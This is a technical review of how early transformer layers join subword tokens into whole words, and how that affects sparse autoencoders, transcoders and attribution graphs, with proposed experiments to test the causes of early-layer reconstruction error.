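In GPT-2 Large, copying the stream after the second block closes only 2.3% of the gap. If GPT-2 small behaves similarly, most of the joining happens after its first attention sublayer, even though that sublayer may already favor the right pairs, as the weight analysis suggests.

Early activations also predict whether joining will succeed. Busigin and Pinter took the average activation for the most successful fifth of splits and subtracted the average for the least successful fifth. Projecting new activations from Layer 2 of Llama 2 7B onto this direction separated the two groups with an AUROC of 0.94 for isolated words and 0.97 for words in sentences. Across the twelve models, each at its own depth from the table, AUROC ranged from 0.76 to 0.94 for isolated words and from 0.86 to 0.99 for words in sentences. The test left out the middle three fifths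 of splits, which makes it easier than predicting the outcome for an arbitrary word.

All of these measurements use words that the model normally receives whole. Rare words and names, which tokenizers do split, have no single-token version to compare with. Kaplan and colleagues provide some evidence that models also join the pieces of these words, but not that the same components do it at the same depth.

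### Why whole words could be harder to code

GPT-2's vocabulary allows about 2.5 billion pairs of tokens. Most never occur, but the number of actual words is still large. *Understanding Subword Compositionality of Large Language Models* (Peng, Chai and Søgaard, 2025) draws on a collection of 577,374 English words, more than 23 times the number of latents in each of Bloom's SAEs.

As a rough estimate from Zipf's law, an SAE with one latent for each of the 24,576 most common items would cover about 94% of token occurrences in GPT-2's vocabulary, but only 77% of word occurrences in a vocabulary of 577,374 words. Including phrases and names would lower the coverage further. Dooms and Wilhelm's estimate for common token pairs suggests that SAEs do use much of their width on combinations.

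Forming a word may also reduce sparsity because old and new information share one vector. After the word has formed, the residual stream at "arian" may still contain the original embedding of "arian", the copy of "Libert", and the new direction for the whole word. An SAE with a separate latent for each would need three active latents, where one was enough at the embedding.

As with "walked", a wide enough SAE can avoid the extra active latents by giving the whole sum one latent, since the three parts always occur together in "Libertarian". Joining subwords into words therefore doesn't have to raise L0, but keeping L0 down requires a wider dictionary. SAE suites that fix both L0 and dictionary width have more error.

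The reconstruction error could be substantial if the dictionary has latents for the pieces but none for the word. Suppose the two pieces and the word each contribute a vector of length 1, all at right angles. The latents for the pieces then reconstruct only two thirds of the squared length. Adding more latents for pieces doesn't help, because the MLP produced the word's vector from the combination of the pieces.

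### Is a word's vector the sum of its pieces?

If the vector for a word is the sum of the vectors for its pieces, the dictionary doesn't need a latent for every word. Peng and colleagues tested this on 3,432 words that are single tokens in six models but can also be built from two other tokens, such as "limit" from "li" and "mit". They ran each piece through the model separately and added the resulting vectors. Using 2,745 of the words, they found the rotation that best maps these sums onto the whole-word vectors. For the remaining 687, they checked whether the whole-word vector nearest to the rotated sum was the correct one.

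Adding the vectors worked better than multiplying them or taking their absolute difference, but the results varied by model. In Gemma 2 9B and Aya Expanse 8B, the sums matched the whole words well, including in later layers. In Qwen2.5-7B and Falcon-7B, they matched well in early layers and worse towards the end. In Llama 3 and 3.1, the match was only moderate at the embedding and almost disappeared right after it. When both pieces went through the model together, so that the second could attend to the first, Llama's sums matched well in the middle layers too.

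Words with recognisable parts, such as "prepared", matched better than words without them, such as "limit", probably because "li" and "mit" contribute nothing to the meaning of "limit".

If the sum of the subword vectors matched the word's vector well after a rotation, an SAE would need at most a second set of directions for the subwords, not one for each word, because rotating a sum gives the sum of the rotated pieces. But finding the right word is easier than reconstructing its vector accurately. The sum can be closer to the correct word's vector than to any other and still leave much of that vector's variance unexplained.

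### A grammar in which the true variables are known

Nobody has a complete list of the variables that a model represents in real text. Cagnetta and Acevedo avoided this problem by training a small transformer on an artificial language. Each sentence starts as one symbol, which a rule replaces with two. Further rules replace each of those with two, and after five levels the sentence has 32 tokens. Each of the language's 32 symbols can be replaced by any of eight pairs, and no two symbols share a pair. A pair of tokens is therefore like a word made of two pieces, and the symbol it replaced, its parent, is like a meaning that can be spelled in eight ways.

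Every sentence has 63 variables (32 tokens and 31 hidden symbols), all of which can be recovered exactly. The transformer has five blocks, learned position vectors and 768 dimensions. By the end of training, it predicted the next token almost as well as the rules allow.

Cagnetta and Acevedo then tried to write each activation x as a sum of one contribution per variable:

x = b + g₁(Z₁) + g₂(Z₂) + … + g₆₃(Z₆₃) + ε

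The function g₁ assigns a fixed vector to each of the 32 values of the variable Z₁, and the other functions do the same for their variables. Least squares gives the best-fitting vectors, separately for each layer and position. The residual ε is the part that no sum of such vectors can describe, such as an effect that appears only when two variables have particular values together.

This regression is a stricter test than a linear probe, which predicts a variable from the activation. If an activation encodes only the first token, a probe can still partly predict the token's parent, because the two are correlated. The regression includes all the variables at once, so it attributes the whole activation to the token and none of it to the parent.

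The table shows the residual as a percentage of the variance. The last row is the unweighted average over the first 16 positions, calculated from the published values.

| Position | After one block | After two blocks | After three blocks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| 3 | 0.8 | 13.3 | 20.0 |
| 4 | 1.2 | 0.6 | 0.5 |
| 8 | 1.5 | 11.0 | 5.0 |
| 12 | 1.5 | 0.5 | 40.1 |
| 15 | 1.6 | 19.5 | 37.9 |
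| Average, 1–16 | 0.7 | 5.4 | 19 |

The residual is at most about 2% after one block, but reaches about 20% after two and 40% or slightly more at some positions after three. The averages are much lower because many activations consist almost entirely of one variable.

The closest parallel to detokenization is at position 2 after the first block, where the first pair is complete. The parent's code accounts for 99.1% of the variance there, and the current token's code has almost disappeared. The 256 possible pairs have been reduced to 32 parents, so an SAE could represent this activation with one latent per parent. The vector for the joined pair is as easy to code as a token embedding.

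The residual grows when variables from several levels share an activation. At position 15 after two blocks, the current token accounts for 29.1% of the variance and the last completed pair for 43.6%, and the residual is 19.5%. At position 12, one code accounts for nearly all of the variance after two blocks. A block later, the activation contains variables from three levels and the residual is 40.1%. In this model, accumulating information from several levels is a bigger obstacle to sparse decomposition than joining two tokens.

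### What the residual means for an SAE

An SAE may still work where the regression leaves a large residual. The regression has no terms for effects that depend on two variables together. An SAE can represent such an effect with a latent for each pair of values, although this requires a wider dictionary.

The regression also can't adjust a code's strength to context. Suppose the model keeps the current token's code half the time and drops it otherwise, depending on context. The best fixed vector is then half as long as the code, which leaves 50% of the variance unexplained. An SAE latent can represent both cases without error by being on when the model keeps the code and off when it drops it.

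In another respect, the regression is easier than an SAE's task because it fits a new set of vectors at every position, while an SAE uses one dictionary for all positions. The regression's residual is therefore neither an upper nor a lower bound on an SAE's error, and Cagnetta and Acevedo didn't train SAEs on this model.

Most English words have one standard spelling, so joining their pieces doesn't reduce the number of possibilities as it does in the grammar, where eight pairs share a parent. Real words also vary in length, and their frequencies are very uneven. The five-block model resolves roughly one level of the grammar per block in its first layers, but a 30-block model may not. The results come from one grammar and one training run.

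The SAE scores that Cagnetta and Acevedo report for real models show no collapse of a similar size. Either the non-additive part is smaller in those models, or the SAEs represent much of it with latents for combinations.

### Does joining words explain the early fall?

The fall in Qwen3-1.7B, a rotary model, happens in layers 2 to 4. These are about the same layers where the MLPs contribute most to joining two-piece words in the rotary models that Busigin and Pinter tested. The fall affects the MLP output but not the attention output, as expected if the new word directions come from the MLPs.

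The explanation could also account for high delta loss despite high explained variance. According to Busigin and Pinter, attention brings a small signal from the earlier piece. An SAE could lose that signal with little effect on its squared error, and the next MLP would then fail to form the word.

GPT-2 fits this explanation less well. Its delta loss jumps at the same depth as Qwen3's, but the larger GPT-2 models don't join even two-piece words until layer 7. If joining caused both jumps, GPT-2's should come later than Qwen3's or be spread over more layers. GPT-2 small might join words in earlier layers, but Busigin and Pinter didn't test it.

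A comparison between model families counts against the idea that non-additive mixtures cause the early difficulty. Adding up subwords fails almost immediately in Llama 3.1, where He, Shu and colleagues report no early difficulty for SAEs. It works well in the early layers of Qwen2.5, the predecessor of the family in which the fall occurs. The clinical model also counts against the idea, since it has no words to assemble and its error still rises steeply over the first three blocks.

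Split words also make up a limited share of text. When Kaplan and colleagues gave multi-token words their own vocabulary entries, the number of tokens fell by 10.5% to 14.5%. Each merged word saves at least one token, so the last pieces of these words made up at most that share of the original tokens. Kaplan and colleagues left out rare words in some datasets and words the model couldn't decode, so the full share is somewhat higher.

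If only 10% to 15% of positions were affected, their loss would have to rise by about 0.7 to 1.1 on average to produce GPT-2's jump of 0.11. That increase is large but possible. For the 20% of splits that Llama 2 7B joined least well, the divergence between its predictions for the split and intact words was 1.86, which would equal the extra loss if its predictions for the intact words were correct. Phrases and names made of whole words would add affected positions, and errors can also spread to later tokens.

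Joining subwords into words may therefore contribute to the fall in Qwen3, but no one has shown that it is the cause. The easiest test would use existing SAEs and measure content FVU and delta loss separately for single-token words, first pieces and last pieces in the early layers. If joining is the problem, the error at last pieces should rise above the error at the other positions in layers 2 to 4 of Qwen3, and the fall should mostly disappear when last pieces keep their original activations.

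Busigin and Pinter's pairs would allow a more direct test. One could replace the activation at the last piece of a successful split with its SAE reconstruction, then measure canonicity to see whether the SAE preserves what the model needs to form the word. The intact word, reconstructed at the same layer, would serve as a control. Because artificial splits are unfamiliar input for the SAE, the test should include words that the tokenizer splits naturally, with Kaplan and colleagues' repetition prompt as the measure.

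Training SAEs on the artificial grammar would separate the possible causes. The true variables are known at every position, so researchers could check whether the error varies with the number of variables in an activation, the size of the non-additive residual, or the width of the dictionary.

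## What sparse dictionaries show about the formation of early features

Suppose the tokenizer splits "poor" into "po" and "or", and an SAE trained after the second block has a latent that is active at "or". The latent may copy the token "or", whose embedding is still in the residual stream, detect the completed word, or be one part of a broader feature, such as poverty, that the model finishes several blocks later. Reading the texts that activate the latent most strongly doesn't always distinguish these possibilities, especially when a piece like "arian" occurs in only a few words.

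### Testing what a latent responds to

A better method is to change one thing about the input at a time. The pairs Busigin and Pinter used to study word formation allow this, because "po" + "or" and "err" + "or" end in the same token. The table shows what each interpretation predicts.

| Change to the input | Copy of the token "or" | Detector of "poor" | Part of a feature for poverty |
|---|---|---|---|
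| Keep "or" but replace "po" with "err" | no change | switches off | weakens or switches off |
| Enter "poor" as a single token | switches off | stays on | stays on |
| Keep "po" + "or" but make the earlier text about workmanship instead of money | no change | no change | weakens |

Comparing a latent's value before the encoder's threshold is safer than recording whether the latent is active. In a TopK SAE, a latent can become inactive because others have become stronger. A wide dictionary may also have a single latent for all the features that occur together in "poor", including the token "or". The ordinary latent for "or" would then be inactive in that word even though the token's embedding is still present, so the test needs several words with the same ending.

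A unit that scores highly at predicting a phrase may not detect it. Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026), in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, looked for units that predict each of 1,500 two-word phrases from web text. The best single MLP neurons reached an average AUROC of 0.988, but they almost never activated most strongly on the phrase they predicted. A neuron can get such a score by being moderately active on the phrase and inactive on most other text, even if it is more active on something else. Transcoder latents chosen the same way activated most strongly on the right phrase in 75.6% of cases.

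### Transcoders and the first MLP

An SAE on the residual stream describes a running total, so it doesn't separate what a block has just added from what was already there. A transcoder describes the MLP's step from input to output:

f = σ(W_enc·x_mid + b_enc)

ŷ = W_dec·f + b_dec

A transcoder is trained to minimise the squared difference between its output ŷ and the MLP's real output. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability methods, describes SAEs as often sufficient for the residual stream but transcoders as essential for analysing MLPs. The main motivation for transcoders, given in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (2024), is to describe how an MLP behaves in general and not only on one input.

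This is especially useful in the first block of a rotary model, where the MLP's input consists entirely of token embeddings and linear maps of them. If w is the encoder direction of one latent, and we leave rescaling aside, then

w·x_mid = w·e_t + Σ a_hs·(w·W_h·e_s)

Here e_t is the embedding of the current token, and the sum runs over every head h and every position s the head attends to. W_h is the map the head applies, and a_hs is its attention weight on position s. Both w·e_t and w·W_h·e_s are fixed numbers that one can calculate for the whole vocabulary without running the model.

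We can use the formula to tell whether the latent in the first row of the table copies a token or detects a combination. If w·e_t for "arian" exceeds the latent's threshold by itself, the latent copies the token. If the sum exceeds the threshold only with the term for "Libert" added, the latent detects the combination. After the first block, the stream also contains the output of a nonlinear MLP, but we can replace that output with the latents of earlier transcoders and include them in the same sum.

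McDougall and colleagues released transcoders for every MLP in the Gemma 3 models, including the first, so the weights needed for this calculation are already available. They don't report transcoder scores for each layer.

A transcoder only has to match the MLP's output, and it may compute that output differently from the MLP. When a phrase is very common, the first MLP receives nearly the same input each time, so a single latent could memorise the corresponding output even if many neurons produced it. Shabalin and Piotrowski looked for signs of this mismatch in 13 public transcoders for Gemma, Qwen and Llama models. They counted a latent as a neuron feature if its encoder and decoder directions both closely matched those of one MLP neuron.

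Neuron features account for more than half of all latent activity in late layers, but in Gemma 3 4B their share is close to zero in the first layers. This low share matters because, when the input changes slightly, the output that the other latents predict changes differently from the MLP's. Shabalin and Piotrowski also argue that only neuron features recur reliably when training starts from a different random state.

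Their own counts support the second claim less well in wide dictionaries. With 32,000 latents, 7,600 of the 9,800 that recurred in another run were neuron features. With a million latents, only 10,500 of the 22,000 that recurred were neuron features, so more than half matched no single neuron.

The scarcity of neuron features in early layers therefore has two possible explanations. Early transcoders may describe the MLP's output without describing how the MLP computes it, or early MLPs may really use many neurons for each word. The second explanation would fit Shabalin and Piotrowski's suggestion that early neurons respond to more unrelated things. To tell which explanation holds for a particular latent, one could nudge the MLP's input along the latent's encoder direction and measure whether the MLP's real output moves along the latent's decoder direction.

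### A linear path around the latents

A skip transcoder adds a linear map of the input, which bypasses the latents:

ŷ = W_dec·f + b_dec + W_skip·x

The matrix W_skip captures the roughly linear part of the MLP's behaviour. McDougall and colleagues found that adding it lowers FVU at the same L0, both for ordinary transcoders and for the cross-layer ones described below. Some of the gain may come simply from having more parameters.

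In the first block, W_skip acts much like the lookup table in Tokenized SAEs, because W_skip·e_t is a fixed vector for each token. W_skip is less flexible, since one matrix produces the vectors for the whole vocabulary.

It should be of much less help with joined words. Let a be 1 when attention has brought in "Libert" and 0 otherwise, and let b be 1 when the current token is "arian". The MLP's signal for the whole word is the product ab. If a and b are independent and each equals 1 with probability p, the best linear prediction of ab is p·a + p·b − p², which explains a share of its variance equal to

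2p/(1 + p)

For p = 0.01, that is only 2%. Pieces of real words are not independent. If "arian" always followed "Libert", ab would equal a, and a linear map could predict ab perfectly. But a single matrix would have to do this for tens of thousands of words at once.

In early layers, a skip connection should therefore handle much of the token-by-token computation and leave the latents to describe combinations. If so, fewer latents should copy tokens, and FVU may improve most in the first MLP. Nobody has published the comparison by layer. However, W_skip itself remains an unlabelled dense matrix.

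### Cross-layer transcoders

A word that the model detects in the first block may affect many later MLPs. Separate transcoders need a new latent for it in every layer. A cross-layer transcoder lets each latent contribute to the output of its own layer and all later ones:

ŷ^l = Σ W_dec^(k→l)·f^k, summed over all layers k ≤ l

According to *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* (2026), this makes it possible to distinguish new features from those that the model carries forward.

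In *Cross-Layer TopK*, Zhuo, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained cross-layer transcoders on all 36 blocks of Qwen3-8B, with 32,768 latents per layer. With ten active latents per layer, the fraction of variance unexplained (FVU) was about 5% to 12% in the first few layers, above 40% in layers 15 to 19 and below 4% in the last.

The early score is better than it looks, because the prediction for the first layer can use only that layer's ten latents, while the prediction for layer 16 can use 160. Massive activations are unlikely to explain the score, since Zhuo and colleagues discarded tokens with extreme activations, almost all of them at the start of a text. In this model, the outputs of the first MLPs are among the easiest to predict with a sparse code. However, the sparse code could damage the model's predictions in ways that FVU doesn't measure, and there are no delta losses by layer to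 check this.

Zhuo and colleagues then kept the total of 360 active latents per token but learned their distribution across layers during training. Layer 3 received 13.8 latents on average, more than expected from its low error, and the last layer received only 0.9. The first layer improved the most, by 2.0 percentage points. Zhuo and colleagues attribute the large early allocation to an early latent's ability to write to all later layers with little extra overhead.

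The same incentive makes it risky to read a cross-layer latent as evidence of when a feature forms. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* shows this problem in a toy model whose true computation is known. The transcoder can replace a chain of several steps with a sum of single steps that gives the same outputs.

Suppose that a model combines "New" and "York" in its second block and adds "Times" in its fifth. If attention has already brought all three words to one position in the first block, a cross-layer transcoder could detect the newspaper there with one latent and write the result directly into the fifth block's output. This takes one active latent instead of the two needed to match the real computation, so training for sparsity would favor it. The feature for the newspaper would then appear to form four blocks too early. One could test for this by removing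 the "New York" signal from the real model after the second block. If the fifth block no longer produces the newspaper signal, the model does use the intermediate step.

### Removing what the previous layer predicts

Residualized SAEs apply a similar idea to the residual stream. Poduval, Yeung and colleagues (2026), in *ReSAE*, choose a few layers and fit a linear map from each chosen layer to the next. With h₁ and h₂ as the activations at two successive chosen layers, the later SAE trains only on the remainder:

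r₂ = h₂ − (A·h₁ + c)

To reconstruct h₂, they add the SAE's output r̂₂ to the prediction from the reconstructed earlier layer:

ĥ₂ = A·ĥ₁ + c + r̂₂

The table compares residualized SAEs with ordinary ones. The Pythia ranges cover 40 to 320 active latents per layer. The Gemma ranges cover different spacings between the chosen layers, with 160 active latents per layer. The Gemma rows give the rise in loss when all chosen layers are replaced in a single run, so each SAE after the first receives input already changed by the earlier replacements.

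| Measure | Ordinary SAEs | Residualized SAEs |
|---|---|---|
| Variance explained, Pythia-1.4B | 82.3% to 90.2% | 78.0% to 86.4% |
| Rise in loss, Gemma 2 9B | 1.59 to 2.37 | 0.74 to 1.09 |

Residualized SAEs thus explain less variance than ordinary SAEs but do about half the damage in Gemma. In Pythia, they do better in this test with 160 or 320 active latents, while ordinary SAEs do better when the code is very sparse. Poduval and colleagues conclude that residualizing directs the SAEs towards the parts of the activation that later computation uses.

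The number of latents available for each reconstruction probably also contributes. An ordinary SAE reconstructs each layer from that layer's latents alone, but the residualized reconstruction of Pythia's fourth layer also includes latents from the first three. With 160 active latents per layer, up to about 640 can affect it. The comparison is therefore fair only in the total number of latents across all layers.

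Poduval and colleagues report no separate scores for the first chosen layer, which is layer 0 in Pythia and layer 2 in Gemma. Nothing comes before it in the chain, so its SAE is an ordinary one, trained on activations with the mean removed.

Starting the chain at the token embedding would extend the method to the first block. In a rotary model, the token fully determines the embedding, so the starting point would not need an SAE. The first remainder would contain only what attention brought from other tokens and what the first block computed nonlinearly from the current one. Based on the calculation for "Libertarian", most of the signal for rare joined words should remain in it. Latents trained on this remainder would be much less likely to copy tokens.

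### Following latents from layer to layer

Laptev, Balagansky and others took a different approach and traced the latents of existing SAEs. In *Analyze Feature Flow to Enhance Interpretation and Steering in Language Models* (2025), they compare the direction d of a latent in the residual stream after a block with the directions d_k of all latents at an earlier point P:

s(P) = the largest value of d·d_k

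All directions have length 1, so s(P) is a cosine. It is calculated for the residual stream before the block, the block's attention output, and its MLP output. Together, the three values suggest where the latent came from.

| Match in the stream before the block | Match in the attention or MLP output | Likely origin |
|---|---|---|
| high | low | carried forward |
| high | high | already present, then modified |
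| low | high | created by this block |
| low | low | unexplained |

Laptev and colleagues applied this to Gemma 2 2B, using SAEs with about 16,000 latents, and checked on four sets of text whether matching latents were active at the same time. In layers 0 to 5, many latents had no active match, and they label these "From nowhere". The pattern settled by about layer 5. After layer 18, most latents continued from the layer before.

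Many new features appearing in the first blocks would produce this result and would fit the timing of word formation. The direction for a completed word need not resemble the direction for either of its pieces. The method may also miss attention's role, because the heads that join words in Llama 2 7B write vectors that barely align with the direction for the finished word.

Unstable dictionaries could produce the same result. If early dictionaries in Gemma vary between training runs as much as Delisle and Tan's did in Pythia-1.4B, many latents would have no match in the dictionary before the block, even if the block had changed nothing. A useful control would be to match each early SAE's latents with those of another SAE trained on the same layer. McDougall and colleagues released repeated training runs for Gemma 3, but the single-layer SAEs among them don't include the first few layers.

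Laptev and colleagues also tested matches causally by removing the matching latent's contribution from the activation and checking whether the later latent switched off. Removing the closest match worked much better than removing one chosen at random from the five closest. The same intervention could test whether an early latent for "poor" contributes to a later feature for poverty. It would not show that the early latent already represents poverty, since removing a latent that only encodes the word could have the same effect.

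In *Residual Stream Analysis with Multi-Layer SAEs*, Lawson, Farnik and colleagues (2024) avoided matching by training a single SAE on residual stream activations taken after every block. They expected latents to switch on at some layer and stay on. To measure this, they divided a latent's activation at each layer by its total over all layers and treated the results as a probability distribution over depth.

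A latent that is active at layer 0 for half of its tokens and at layer 5 for the other half would have a layer variance of 6.25 over all tokens but zero for any single token. Over ten million tokens, many of the real latents were active at several layers, but for any one token they were mostly active at a single layer. The variance for one token was about 1% to 10% of the latent's overall variance.

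Lawson and colleagues interpret this as drift in how the model represents information as it moves through the layers. Competition between latents may contribute, because the SAE keeps only 32 at each layer, and a feature that stays in the stream can be dropped when stronger ones appear. Word length is another possible cause in the early layers. A latent for a kind of word could become active after two blocks for a two-piece word and after six for a longer one.

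Among the models tested, Llama 3.2 3B had an unusually large share of latents active only in the first block's output. Some of these may be token latents that the model soon overwrites, but the study doesn't examine what activates them. It also leaves out the embedding, so it can't show which latents were already present before the first block.

Crosscoders have a similar problem. *fmxcoders* reports that only one or two layers drive the typical latent, and that these latents mostly respond to surface patterns such as digits.

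### Leaving the early layers out

Some researchers skip the first layers on purpose. RouteSAE, from *Route Sparse Autoencoder to Interpret Large Language Models* (2025), trains a single SAE and a router that chooses which layer to use for each token. *ScopeSAE* (Zeng, Fu and colleagues, 2026) instead chooses the layer whose activation most affects the model's prediction. Both methods consider only layers between about a quarter and three quarters of the model's depth (layers 3 to 11 of the 16 in Llama-3.2-1B). Both papers justify this range with earlier research showing that the first layers mainly handle detokenization.

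There is a good case for leaving out the earliest layers if the goal is to find concepts that influence predictions. Many latents in early-layer dictionaries represent tokens, and a method that minimizes reconstruction error will tend to choose the layer where that error is lowest. When Zeng and colleagues trained RouteSAE, its router chose layer 3, the earliest one allowed, for 99.4% of tokens, which they attribute to that layer being the easiest to reconstruct. If the first three layers had been included, the router might well have chosen an even earlier one, and RouteSAE might have learned mostly token latents.

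Zeng and colleagues' own method gives some reason to doubt that early layers hold little else. They sorted 100 of its latents by type and recorded which layers supplied their strongest activations. For latents that respond to a concept across different words, 74.7% of these activations came from layers 3 to 5, compared with 25.5% for latents tied to single tokens, punctuation or noise. One latent for imposing or enforcing rules drew 41 of its 42 examples from layer 3. They caution that the layer that matters most for a prediction need not be the one that represents a concept most strongly. The sample is also small, and it can't show what happens before layer 3.

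The exclusion is much more harmful to circuit analysis. An attribution graph traces a prediction back to the tokens that caused it. Its nodes are the token embeddings, the active latents and the predicted token, plus an error node wherever the transcoder fails to reproduce an MLP's output. Error nodes have no incoming connections, so the graph can't trace influence back past them.

Zhuo and colleagues measure completeness, the average share of a node's incoming influence that comes from non-error nodes. Their best transcoder scores 0.902. They also measure replacement, the share of influence from the tokens to the prediction that avoids error nodes along the whole path. The same transcoder scores only 0.617 on this measure. Small gaps at each step compound along a path. If 90% of the influence at each step came through latents, only 0.9⁵, or 59%, would remain after five steps.

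Without dictionaries for the first quarter of the model, the entire output of every MLP there becomes an error node. The graph can still show influence that passes around those MLPs, through attention and the residual stream. But in rotary models, words split into two tokens form within the first few blocks, so a later latent for "Libertarian" could lose much of its connection to "Libert" and "arian".

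An analysis can start after the model has joined tokens into words if it only covers what the model does with those words. Explaining why a model misreads a rare name or a misspelling requires the early layers too, because the error may occur while the tokens are being joined. The results for Qwen3-8B suggest that including these layers also adds relatively few latents to the analysis, since a few predict the first MLPs' outputs well.

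Zeng and colleagues tested several of their design choices but not the range of layers. Extending that range down to the embedding would show how often the early layers matter most for a prediction. Applying the tests for "poor" to those layers' latents would then show how many do more than copy a token.
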